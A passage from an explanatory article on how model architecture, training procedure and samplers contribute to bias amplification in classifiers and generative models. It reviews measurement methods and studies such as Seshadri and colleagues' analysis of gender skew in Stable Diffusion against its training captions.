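# How model architecture and sensitivity to input features amplify bias in generative AI output

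## What bias amplification is and where a model's design can cause it

Bias amplification happens when a machine-learning model produces a pattern more often than it appears in some reference, usually the model's training data. If men make up 70% of the lawyers in a collection of captioned photographs, and 80% of the lawyers drawn by an image generator trained on that collection, the generator has amplified the skew by ten percentage points. Researchers have reported the effect in photo-labeling systems, image generators and language models.

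Training data is the most obvious possible cause of bias amplification, but a model's architecture may also contribute. Architecture is the network's fixed design, including the kinds of layers it has, how many there are and how they connect. Different architectures can learn different things from the same examples and rely on different properties of the input. Researchers still dispute how much of the amplification comes from architecture and how much comes from the data, the wording of the prompt or the way they measure it.

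### Three meanings of "bias"

Researchers who study amplification use "bias" to mean a systematic skew in a model's output towards one group or pattern, such as four male lawyers for every female one. The word has two other meanings in the same literature.

Inductive bias is the tendency of a design or training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates it with curve fitting. When data points lie on a straight line, many wiggly high-order curves also pass through all of them, but a fitting method that penalises high-order terms will pick the line. No model can generalise without some such preference, and most of these preferences have nothing to do with social groups.

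Statisticians use "bias" differently, to mean the error that remains on average when someone refits a model to many fresh samples. Variance is how much the fits differ from one sample to the next. A parabola fitted to a curve with many bends has high bias because it misses the same bends every time. An example of high variance is an unconstrained fifteenth-order polynomial fitted to a handful of points, which changes greatly with each new sample.

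### Features, layers and output

A feature is any property of the input, or of the network's internal representation of it, that can influence the output. Examples include an edge, a necktie or the overall brightness in a photograph, and the word "lawyer" or its place in the sentence in a prompt. The more a network's output changes when only one feature changes, the more sensitive the network is to that feature.

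A convolutional layer combines features locally. It slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes a number at each position from the pixels underneath. The weights are the same at every position, so the layer responds to a necktie in much the same way wherever it appears. Because the grid is small, distant parts of the image influence each other only after several layers. Wilson calls this a hard constraint because the designers removed connections and tied weights together, and training cannot undo either.

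Attention, the core operation of the transformer, has no built-in preference for nearby elements. Each element (an image patch, or a token, which is a word or part of one) takes in information from the others, with learned weights that depend on the content. A single layer can therefore link a face to a desk on the far side of the picture. But architecture doesn't fully determine how a trained network behaves. Wilson points out that trained vision transformers can respond even more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks do, although only the convolutional design has that consistency built in.

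A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. A procedure called the sampler draws one token and appends it, and the cycle repeats. If the model gives "he" a probability of 80% and "she" 20% after a sentence about a lawyer, the share of men in the finished text depends on both those numbers and how the sampler uses them.

A diffusion model works on the whole picture at once. In training, an algorithm adds random noise to images and the network learns to estimate the noise. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, using the network's estimates. In a text-to-image model, an encoder first turns the prompt into numbers, which the network uses to make its estimate at every step.

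### Measuring the excess

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, score amplification for an occupation as

$$|G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where G is one group's percentage in the generated images and T its percentage in the training images. Bias here means distance from an even split. A positive score means that the output lies further from 50% than the data do, a negative score that it lies closer, and zero that the model has kept the skew it was given. Zero is therefore no certificate of fairness. The absolute values also throw away direction: a swing from 30% women to 70% women would score zero, and Seshadri and colleagues leave out occupations whose skew changes sides.

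The same arithmetic works with baselines other than the full training data, and the choice can reverse the verdict. Take an invented generator whose lawyers are 80% male:

| Baseline | Men in the baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All training images of lawyers | 70% | 30 − 20 = +10 |
| Training images whose captions resemble the prompt | 80% | 30 − 30 = 0 |
| Lawyers in the real workforce | 85% | 30 − 35 = −5 |

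The generator's output is more skewed than its training data as a whole, about as skewed as the training examples with matching captions, and less skewed than the profession itself. Seshadri and colleagues stress that comparisons with the training data and with the real world measure different things, since a real-world baseline tests the data and the model together. The examples with matching captions are the fairest baseline for judging a model's design. Captions often state a person's gender and test prompts usually do not, so a comparison with all the training data partly measures that difference in wording.

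### Where the idea came from

The idea of bias amplification dates from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), a study of image recognition that used two collections of photographs, imSitu and MS-COCO. The study reduced imSitu to 212 human activities and about 60,000 images. The model for imSitu names the activity in each image and fills in roles such as the agent (the person doing it). The model for MS-COCO lists the objects in view, from 66 types, and the gender of the person.

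Men were the agents in 33% of the cooking images in the imSitu training set and in 16% of the trained model's cooking predictions for new images, an amplification of 17 points on the scale above. The abstract reports the same result as the gap between women's and men's shares, "over 33%" in training and 68% in the predictions, so the two sets of figures are easy to confuse.

Cooking was an extreme case. On average, the predictions exceeded the training skew by 5.0 percentage points across all activities and 3.6 points across the MS-COCO objects. Amplification occurred in 45.75% of activities and 65.67% of objects. It increased with the initial skew, averaging 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 points for objects where one gender accounted for more than 70% of the training examples.

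The way these models choose labels explains part of the amplification. A convolutional network extracted features from the image, and a conditional random field, which scores combinations of labels jointly, chose the combination with the highest score. Joint scoring lets one label influence another, so if the person at the stove is blurred, "cooking" can make the model more likely to choose "woman". Zhao and colleagues kept the learned weights unchanged and constrained only the final choice of labels, so that predicted gender ratios stayed close to those in the training data. On test images, this cut mean amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. They left open whether other kinds of predictor would amplify bias more or less.

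### Why a model would exceed its data

A recognition system must give one answer per picture, like someone who must guess each toss of a coin that they know lands heads 85% of the time. Guessing heads every time gives the most correct guesses, but it means that heads makes up 100% of the guesses and only 85% of the tosses. A generator that draws its outputs in proportion to the probabilities it has learned lacks this source of exaggeration.

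Its training ought to discourage exaggeration, too. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains the principle of maximum likelihood with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. If p is the chance of heads on each toss, the probability of that result is

$$1140\,p^{17}(1-p)^3$$

which peaks at p = 17/20 = 0.85, exactly the observed share. At p = 1 it falls to zero, because a coin that always lands heads could not have produced the three tails. Language models learn by this criterion and diffusion models by a related one. A model that fits its data well should therefore reproduce a 70% skew as 70%, and Seshadri and colleagues call amplification a paradox for that reason.

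Unlike the coin example, which has one number to learn and no input to interpret, real generators must learn the right proportion for every possible prompt from limited examples, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that they will. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) pose the open problem of making an image model show women in a given profession at the rate the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports. They write that setting the share of women in the training data to that rate is not enough, and that no current training method gives the desired result.

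A model's design can intervene at three stages.

The encoder determines which features of a prompt reach the rest of the model. The image generator Stable Diffusion reads prompts through the text encoder of CLIP, a separate model that learned to match images with captions. If CLIP has learned to associate "engineer" with men, that association is present before the first denoising step. Seshadri and colleagues could not isolate CLIP's contribution because its training data are not public. Using a ready-made encoder is a design decision, but the skew it introduces comes from someone else's data, so the effects of design and data are hard to separate.

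A network can amplify bias as it learns its weights. Many settings of the weights fit a finite training set about equally well, and the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. If a person's gender is easier to detect than the thing the network should be learning, the network may use gender as a stand-in. In controlled tests on image classifiers, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that amplification occurred mainly when group membership was easier to detect than the intended target. Balancing the data does not remove the problem. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports accuracy gaps between equally large groups, and these gaps varied with the classifier's architecture, size and training time. It is hard to predict in general whether such factors will increase or reduce bias. In the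 mathematical model of *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), longer training increases amplification under one set of conditions and reduces bias below the baseline under another.

The sampler, which draws the output from the trained network's predictions, can shift proportions that the network has learned correctly. A language model that gives "he" a probability of 80% will write "he" every time if the sampler always takes the most probable token. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva et al., 2025) shows that sampler settings alone can raise or lower bias in diffusion models without any change to the trained network. One common setting is the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the image follows the prompt.

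### The case that data explain nearly everything

In *A Note on Data Biases in Generative Models*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) warn against treating datasets as the only cause of societal bias, though their experiment shows that data can be one cause. They quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who wrote in 2020 that "ML systems are biased when data is biased," and demonstrate his claim with a model that separates the content of an image from the dataset it belongs to. They used the same network to render the same content as if it came from a different dataset. Faces from a varied collection of photographs gained make-up and lost wrinkles when rendered in the style of a celebrity collection.

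The best statistical evidence for the training data as the source of bias comes from Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They examined 131 CLIP models with 55 architectures and 26 training datasets. Their 26 tests measured whether a model's internal representations place one group closer to pleasant concepts than another, for example young people closer than old people. In a regression over all 3,406 results, the choice of dataset predicted the strength of these associations, while architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect.

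This null result is serious evidence against blaming design for bias, but it covers a narrow range of designs. Every text encoder in the sample was a transformer, and only 17 of the 131 models used a convolutional image encoder. The tests also measured associations inside an encoder, not how often a generator depicts one group or another. Ghate and colleagues distinguish text-to-image systems as more complex.

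*LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared two kinds of language model, Llama-type transformers and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. It found that training data had by far the largest influence on how prediction error on one body of text relates to error on another. However, prediction error doesn't directly measure social bias, since a model can predict text well on average and still get lawyers' pronouns wrong.

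*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models do more than mirror their data. It cites studies in which effects were larger in a model's output than in the training data and in the people who wrote it. It also cites a preference among language models for machine-written text, a preference the training data are unlikely to contain. However, the first finding depends on an accurate baseline, and the new preference could come from a later stage of training as easily as from the architecture. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared ten language models with three datasets and found amplification in a minority (15–44%) of the effects measured; the models dampened or reversed the rest. The two models with the most similar biases, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, came from different families.

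Image generators seem to offer a direct test of whether a model's design affects its output. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared diffusion models trained on the same small pictures of animals and vehicles. Some were U-Nets, a largely convolutional design, and others were transformers. Each model started from the same noise, and the sampler added no randomness. Even for the least similar pair of models, about 70% of the paired images passed a strict threshold for near-copies, so the different designs had learned almost the same mapping from noise to picture. However, the agreement between U-Nets and transformers fell sharply when the task was to fill in missing parts of an image, and older kinds of generator did not show it at all.

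Two designs can depart from the data in the same way, so their agreement does not prove that either is faithful to it. Some departure is unavoidable if a model is to make anything new. Zhang and colleagues show that a diffusion model that fitted a finite training set perfectly would only reproduce its training images, as theirs did when the set was small. A model that makes new images has to fill the gaps between examples, and its inductive bias can influence how it fills them. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) attributes the filling to two properties of the convolutional design: each pixel depends only on its neighbourhood, and the same rule applies everywhere. From those assumptions and the training images, the theory predicted individual outputs of trained networks. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* presents evidence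 that the first property arises from the statistics of the images rather than from the convolutional design.

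## How training overuses weak features: experiments on classifiers

The idea that amplification can start with individual features comes from work on classifiers, which assign labels to inputs and are simpler to analyse than generators. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) define amplification as the gap between a class's share of a model's predictions and its true share. The classes need not be social groups. If 50% of the faces in a collection are labelled "attractive" and a classifier gives that label to 58% of the faces, the amplification is 8 percentage points. Part of such an excess would appear even in the best possible classifier, and part comes from the training method.

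### Falling back on the commoner class

When an example's features carry little information about its class, a classifier is most accurate if it predicts the more common class nearly every time. Leino and colleagues analyze this for two classes whose features are normally distributed, vary independently within each class and have the same spread in both. The amplification B of the best classifier then depends only on p, the share of the more common class, and D, the distance between the class averages measured in units of the features' spread (the Mahalanobis distance).

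$$B = (1-p)\left[1 - \Phi(\beta + D/2)\right] - p\,\Phi(\beta - D/2), \qquad \beta = -\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The classifier gives the rarer label to a fraction Φ(β + D/2) of the examples in the rarer class and a fraction Φ(β − D/2) of the examples in the more common class. The first term is therefore the share of all examples that the classifier wrongly assigns to the more common class, and the second is the share that it wrongly assigns to the rarer class.

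With a 75% majority and a distance of 0.5, β is −2 ln 3, or about −2.20, and the two fractions are Φ(−1.95) ≈ 2.6% and Φ(−2.45) ≈ 0.7%. The rarer label makes up 0.25 × 2.6% + 0.75 × 0.7% ≈ 1.2% of the predictions. The more common class therefore makes up 75% of the examples but 98.8% of the predictions, an amplification of 23.8 percentage points. The classifier is right 75.1% of the time, barely more often than if it ignored the features. At a distance of 2, the more common class would get only 78.6% of the predictions. If the classes are equally common, B is zero at any distance.

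Leino and colleagues call this excess unavoidable because any correction makes the classifier less accurate. The formula roughly matches results on real data. For a drug consumption dataset with a 78% majority and a distance of 0.86, it gives an excess of about 16 percentage points, and a simple classifier showed 12. For a diabetes dataset with a 66% majority and a distance of 1.15, it gives 9, and the classifier showed 8.

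### Giving weak features too much weight

When classes are balanced, the best classifier has no skew, so any skew in a trained classifier must come from training. Leino and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a few examples.

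Leino and colleagues used synthetic data with two equally common classes and two strong features, one pointing to each class. The remaining features were weak and all pointed to one class. A weak feature's average differed between the classes by as much as a strong feature's, but its variance was 10 instead of 1, so its ideal weight was a tenth as large. When training examples were scarce, gradient descent gave the weak features more than their ideal weight. Overweighting one weak feature has little effect, but the effects of hundreds that point to the same class add up, and their noise pushes examples of the other class across the decision boundary. Leino and colleagues showed this overweighting experimentally but did not derive it.

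The results are averages over 100 training runs at each setting, with training sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. The classifier's tilt toward one class grew with the number of weak features and shrank as training examples were added. With 256 weak features, the tilt appeared only when those features were noisy enough, and it took more noise to appear with larger training sets. In a separate version with 1,000 weak features of variance 3, the classifier put about 74% of test examples in a class that contained half of them.

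The optimiser mattered more than the type of classifier. A linear support vector machine, which uses a different criterion to separate the classes, tilted just as much under stochastic gradient descent but very little under another optimiser. Logistic regression also tilted less, and in fewer configurations, when it was fitted with L-BFGS. In these experiments, the inductive bias came from the training procedure rather than the architecture.

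Architecture can still influence which features a model relies on. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it. In its synthetic tests, linear models showed little preference for the easier but less reliable feature, but adding a single hidden layer created one. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* supports the link between scarce data and amplification, though it defines amplification as a wider gap in error between groups rather than a surplus of one label. It predicts amplification even when groups are balanced and there are no misleading correlations, and predicts more when a model with more parameters than it needs has about as many features as training examples.

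To apply the idea to deep networks, Leino and colleagues treat the last layer as a linear classifier and the layers before it as computing the features it uses. They trained VGG16, a convolutional network, to predict the label "attractive" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The more common answer was correct for 50.4% of the faces but made up about 58% of the network's predictions.

They then tried two ways of deleting features from the last layer. Feature parity deletes features that point to the majority class until each class has the same number. The "expert" method keeps only the features with the strongest influence in each direction, using cut-offs that minimise the skew without lowering accuracy on the training data.

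| Task | Amplification before (points) | After feature parity | After the expert method | Accuracy before and after the expert method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, "attractive" | 7.7 | 7.7 | 0.2 | 79.6%, 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10, birds or frogs | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 93.0%, 94.0% |
| Prostate data | 47.3 | 47.2 | 10.0 | 52.7%, 90.2% |
| Colon data | 23.1 | 22.9 | 22.6 | 58.5%, 58.7% |
| Synthetic data | 24.1 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 74.9%, 74.8% |

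On CelebA, the expert method removed about 97% of the amplification (the paper gives 95% in its introduction and 98% in its results) without reducing accuracy. This is good evidence that the skew was avoidable and came from the weaker features, but poor evidence that too many features pointed to one class. Only 50.2% of the network's features pointed to the more common class, and balancing the number of features for each class changed nothing. The search also selected cut-offs for low skew, so some reduction was likely whatever the cause. On the synthetic data, where weak features produce the skew by construction, the expert method barely helped.

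### When the group is easier to recognise than the class

Leino and colleagues measure a surplus of one label without considering who receives it. Hall and colleagues added groups to the problem. They randomly sorted the categories of standard image datasets into a positive and a negative class, then inverted some of the images. The inverted and ordinary images were the two groups. In a typical setting, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, so inversion was a useful but imperfect clue to the class. Inversion was also easy to detect, and a network could do so with at least 96% accuracy.

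Amplification was strongest early in training. A 110-layer convolutional network quickly became accurate on images whose class was the usual one for their group, but took much longer to improve on the rest. As training went on, it made more use of the pictured object, and amplification declined, apart from a slight rise at the end. Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles, so that the network had to detect inversion and the pictured object defined the group. This time, the network dampened the bias early in training. In a third test, they overlaid two photographs, one showing the class and one the group, and varied which was more visible. The network dampened the bias when the class photograph dominated, and began to amplify it as the group photograph became more visible.

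Bias amplification was high in the smallest networks, fell to a minimum as network size increased, and rose again in the largest. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network can detect only the easy clue, while a large one detects both clues and uses the group to make more confident predictions. The setting that amplifies bias least is not necessarily the most accurate. For weight decay, a penalty on large weights, accuracy peaked at 0.00019 and amplification was lowest at 0.00052.

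Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification, which agrees with Leino and colleagues. Very small training sets also reduced it, probably because a network that has memorised a few hundred incidental details has not learned the correlation it would otherwise exaggerate. The small-set result doesn't conflict with Leino and colleagues, because the bias from weak features doesn't require a correlation between group and class.

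### Why the majority's traits come first

Hall and colleagues explain the early peak by how easy the clue is, but a difference in group size alone can have a similar effect. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split the training error into a majority part and a minority part. Gradient descent follows the slope of the total error, and if the minority supplies 3% of the examples, its part of the slope is usually small. A step that reduces the total error also reduces the majority's error, except in small regions of the space of possible weights around points where the majority's error is flat.

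Bachoc and colleagues call a model that has settled at such a point, as if the minority did not exist, a stereotypical predictor. They prove that under strong imbalance each one has a close neighbour that takes all the data into account. A one-dimensional example shows why training is slow to reach this neighbour. If the majority's error is x²/2 and the minority's is 0.01(x − c)²/2, the majority's best point is 0 and the best point overall is about 0.01c. Starting from −2c with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent needs about 525 steps to reach 0. The remaining distance to the overall best point is only a two-hundredth of the distance already travelled, but covering 99% of it takes roughly another 450 steps because the slope there is so gentle that each step moves x very little.

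A real network behaved similarly. Bachoc and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on the majority alone and then switched to a full dataset with a 3% minority. The network took 469 passes through the data to reach the representative solution, although its weights changed by only 0.6% of their overall size. This was a deliberately unfavorable starting point. A comparable network that started from random weights reached 99% accuracy overall after 100 passes and on the minority after 140.

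Their practical measure is the "catch-up overcost", the extra training needed for the minority to reach a given accuracy, as a percentage of the training needed to reach it overall. With a threshold of 90%, it was 416% for high-income women in a census dataset and 45% for bluish satellite images, although each group made up 3% of the examples in its dataset.

The overcost also depended on the network's architecture. When one of ten image categories kept only 1% of its pictures, the overcost was 450% for MobileNetV2, the smallest network tested, and 145% for ResNet-101, the largest. Size does not fully explain the difference, since SqueezeNet, with 727,000 parameters, had a slightly lower overcost than VGG11, with 9 million (270% against 291%). Each figure averages only three runs. The measure also depends mainly on training accuracy, which a network can raise by memorising the few minority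 examples.

### From labels to generated output

As with the coin tosses, a model that samples its answers in proportion to its probabilities does not default to the more common class. In the example with a 75% majority and a distance of 0.5, the classifier's probabilities average exactly 75% for the more common class, so sampling would give that class 75% of the answers instead of 98.8%. Accuracy would drop to about 64%, which is a good reason not to use sampling for classification.

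Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, measured how much amplification comes from picking only the model's likeliest answer. They used the task in which Zhao and colleagues had found amplification, naming activities in imSitu photographs. The average amplification was 9.7 points in the model's top answers and 3.2 points in the probabilities behind them. When they adjusted the probabilities to match the training data, the top answers still showed 6.7 points. Picking the likeliest answer therefore caused about two thirds of the amplification, and the learned probabilities caused the rest. Jia and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the probabilities became more extreme as the model overfitted, but they leave the cause open.

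However, a classifier that gives a single answer does not always exaggerate imbalances in its training data. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, labelled 30% of the dogs in a training set as cats and trained a network until it fitted every label. The network then labelled roughly 30% of the dogs in new pictures as cats, whereas a classifier that always chose the more likely label would have labelled none of them as cats. Networks trained to fit their data exactly can behave more like samplers, which choose each label about as often as it occurs in the data.

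Some generators pick the most likely answer. Translation systems commonly use beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial sentences and outputs the best complete one. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared beam search with sampling on German sentences translated into English. Sampling recovered "she" in 35% of the cases where the reference translation had it, and beam search in 4%. But the researchers equalised translation quality by training the beam-search model for only a third of a pass through the data, and a model stopped that early may not yet have learned the rarer pronoun. Better evidence comes from their fully trained models, where beam search favoured male pronouns in translations into English and the female "sie" in translations into German, in each case the more common form in the training data.

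A generator that draws words at random can still distort its model's probabilities. Diffusion language models fill in a row of blanks over several steps. The default sampler of one such model, LLaDA, proposes a word for every blank and keeps the proposals with the highest probability, so it discards a less likely "she" more often than a likely "he". In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) estimate that this rule multiplies the odds of the likelier option by about 2.3, enough to turn a 40% option into a 22% one. When they sampled exactly, the stories closely followed the model's probabilities. In Qwen, an ordinary language model that writes from left to right, always taking the likeliest word raised the share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%. These figures pool different occupations, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

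Overused features are harder to avoid, because they distort the model's probabilities and a faithful sampler will reproduce the distortion. Generators, like classifiers, learn by gradient descent, so they too can start learning the minority late. Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, studied flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns the velocities that carry random noise to data. The network learned clusters of unequal size one at a time, largest first. The time needed to learn the smallest cluster grew as its share of the data to the power −0.72, so learning a cluster with a 4% share would take about 2.7 times as long as learning one with a 16% share. If training stops too early, the model leaves out the rare cluster even under perfect sampling. With enough training,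 the network covered every cluster.

In *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026) present a theory in which a diffusion model first learns the class whose examples vary most, and only a strong imbalance in class size reverses this order. They trained diffusion models on pairs of clothing categories, each made up of sneakers, the most uniform category, and one other. In the pairs they highlight, the models began to copy training pictures of the more varied category first. The theory also predicts that a scarce class takes longer to learn but less time to memorise, so rebalancing the data to close the gap between classes in one of these times widens the gap in the other.

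Generators may also rely less on easy clues. A classifier can stop learning once a clue such as the background gives the right label for most pictures, but a generator must learn the rest of the picture too. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* by using generators as classifiers, picking the label that made a given input most probable. In their cleanest comparison, they trained the same transformer in two ways on a collection of online comments. When trained to predict whether a comment was toxic, it was 35.7% accurate on the group it handled worst. When trained to generate comments from the label, it was 61.4% accurate on that group, but its overall accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%.

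The generative method's advantage depends on the data. In a simplified version with normally distributed features, it ignored a misleading feature after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When Li and colleagues made the reliable feature four times as noisy, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on every measure. They scored only the predicted labels, so a model that avoids shortcuts in this test could still overrepresent men in images of lawyers.

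## Stable Diffusion and its training captions

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on images and captions from LAION-5B, a public dataset gathered from the web, so researchers can compare the images it generates with its training data. Seshadri and colleagues did this for versions 1.4 and 1.5. The developers trained both versions on the English part of the dataset, which has 2.3 billion image-caption pairs, and gave version 1.5 a longer final round of training on higher-quality images.

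The comparison covers 62 occupations and four prompts, none of which mentions gender. For attorneys, the prompts are "A photo of the face of an attorney", "A portrait photo of an attorney", "A photo of an attorney smiling" and "A photo of an attorney at work". Each version of Stable Diffusion generated 500 images for every occupation and prompt, or 124,000 images per version. To sample the training data, Seshadri and colleagues searched the captions for each occupation's name and randomly selected 500 of the matching images.

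CLIP then classified the person in each image as a man or a woman. The researchers kept only images with a single face and a gender prediction of at least 90% confidence. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP to encode its prompts, so the same model helped generate and label the images. As a check, seven people labelled 200 of the images, and CLIP's labels matched the majority's on 98% of them.

Version 1.4 amplified the skew by an average of 12.57 percentage points and version 1.5 by 12.07, measured by how much further the output was from an even split than the training images were.

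### Why captions mention gender

The prompts do not specify gender, but 59.5% of the sampled captions indicated it with a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name. People who write captions are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, captions indicated gender for 68% of those showing women and 30% of those showing men.

This habit alone can make a faithful generator look biased. Women make up 17.6% of the mechanics in the training sample. Discarding every caption that indicates gender leaves 32% of the women and 70% of the men, so the share of women falls to about 9%. A generator that drew 9% women for the prompt "mechanic" would seem to halve their share, even though it matched the training images whose captions, like the prompt, don't indicate gender.

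Seshadri and colleagues use engineers to illustrate how averaging across training captions can make a model appear to amplify bias. Women are 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images. But the 25% is an average of two groups: women are 40% of the engineers where the caption indicates gender and 10% where it doesn't. The generated images match the second group, so the model shows no amplification relative to captions that leave gender out.

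In the detailed results for engineers, women made up 20.6% of the training images but only 0% to 2.6% of the images version 1.4 generated, depending on the prompt. Even against a baseline of 10%, that would be an amplification of 7 to 10 percentage points. Only version 1.5 with the "face" prompt, at 10.6%, comes close to the illustration.

### Making the comparison fairer

Excluding captions that indicated gender lowered version 1.4's average amplification to 8.66 points. The remaining captions differed from the prompts because many described clothing, a setting or an activity that hinted at gender. Some also used the occupation's name in another sense. For example, captions containing "president" included the heads of companies and a basketball team's president of operations, while the model mostly drew heads of state.

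To find better matches, Seshadri and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a model that represents sentences as lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. They selected the 500 captions most similar to each prompt. They avoided CLIP, Stable Diffusion's own encoder, for this step so that any bias in it would not affect the baseline.

| Training images in the baseline | Amplification, version 1.4 (points) | Version 1.5 |
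|---|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| The same, without captions that indicate gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar captions, without those that indicate gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About two thirds of the original amplification therefore disappears when the baseline changes, with no change to the model or its images.

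The researchers also used the random training captions, unchanged, as prompts and generated ten images for each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points, partly because some captions stated the gender, and the model drew the right one 98.4% of the time in those cases. For captions that left gender out, average amplification was 2.05 points. Both amplification figures are small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

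The caption test shows that the model gets the overall gender mix for an occupation about right, but not that it gets the mix right for each caption. Suppose that half the captions for an occupation accompany images of men 80% of the time and the other half accompany images of women 80% of the time. A model that always drew the more likely gender for each caption would exaggerate the skew of every caption, yet its images would still be half men and half women, like the training data. A user who typed only one of those captions would see images of only one gender.

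### What the captions leave unexplained

With the fairest baseline for the original prompts, version 1.4's remaining amplification was 1.11 points for the "face" prompt, 3.06 for "smiling", 4.05 for "at work" and 8.72 for "portrait". Only the last two were statistically significant.

The remaining amplification could come from hints in the captions that the matching missed, or from the model, including its CLIP text encoder, whose effect Seshadri and colleagues could not isolate. Comparing versions 1.4 and 1.5 does not isolate the architecture's effect, because both versions use the same architecture. The experiment limits how much amplification the design could account for, but does not show that the design causes any of it.

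The averages also leave out some of the model's largest departures from its training data, because the amplification score excludes occupations that changed from mostly one gender to mostly the other. Five occupations (assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor) reversed in this way with every prompt in both versions. Women were 65.2% of the supervisors in the training images but between 4.8% and 18.3% of those generated by version 1.4. Seshadri and colleagues have no explanation for these reversals.

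### How wording reverses the skew

The results for attorneys show how much depends on a word or two. Women were 29.2% of the attorneys and 27.6% of the lawyers in the random training samples. Version 1.4 drew the following shares:

| Prompt | Women among attorneys | Women among lawyers | Amplification for attorneys (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of the face of" | 42.8% | 26.5% | −13.6 |
| "A portrait photo of" | 9.4% | 8.0% | +19.8 |
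| "smiling" | 43.1% | 39.0% | −13.9 |
| "at work" | 65.1% | 47.7% | excluded (skew reversed) |

A researcher would conclude that the model strongly amplifies the shortage of female attorneys after testing only the portrait prompt, but that it reduces the shortage after testing only the "face" prompt. The choice of prompt also made a large difference for other occupations. The share of women among physicians rose from 2.0% in portraits to 59.3% at work, and among surgeons from 15.6% to 82.5%.

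This is a clear case of feature sensitivity, because a small change in the input to the same trained network moves the output by more than 50 points. The data could still be the cause, since portraits of attorneys on the web may show more men than pictures of attorneys at work do, and a good model should learn that difference. However, the portrait prompt also still had the most amplification after the researchers matched the captions, so the data they could match do not explain all of its skew.

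### Comparing the output with the workforce

The finding that Stable Diffusion mostly follows its captions seems to conflict with *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022). The researchers generated 100 images for each of ten occupations, using the same "photo of the face of" wording, and compared the results with US labour statistics. By their count, 99% of the software developers in the images were white, compared with 56% of those in the American workforce. Every flight attendant in the images was a woman, although women are only a slight majority of the profession in the statistics they used.

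The images sometimes reversed a real pattern instead of exaggerating it. In the US, a larger share of cooks than of chefs are white, but most of the cooks in the images were non-white and most of the chefs were white. Bianchi and colleagues connect this to prestige, as chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks.

Their method of counting may overstate the extremes. They averaged CLIP's representations of photographs separately for people who identified as white, Black or Asian, and assigned each generated face to the nearest average. A face only slightly closer to the white average than to the others therefore counts as fully white.

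Even if the counts are exact, they are compatible with the results of Seshadri and colleagues, because comparing output with a real-world baseline measures the combined effect of the data and the model. If nearly all web photographs captioned "flight attendant" show women, a generator that copies those proportions perfectly will draw a woman nearly every time, regardless of women's actual share of the workforce. Bianchi and colleagues measured the whole gap between the workforce and the output, while Seshadri and colleagues measured only the part that arises after data collection.

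For the "face" prompt, which both teams used, that later part averaged only 1.11 points after caption matching. If this average holds for the occupations in the earlier study, most of the gender gap in that study was already present in the relevant training images. The same reasoning cannot be applied to the 43-point gap for white software developers, because Seshadri and colleagues did not measure race.

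Results also vary with the country whose statistics serve as the baseline. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that four generations of Stable Diffusion underrepresented women by at least 20 points on average relative to US labour statistics, whereas *BAFIS* (2026) found no increase in bias relative to German statistics.

### Later comparisons with training data

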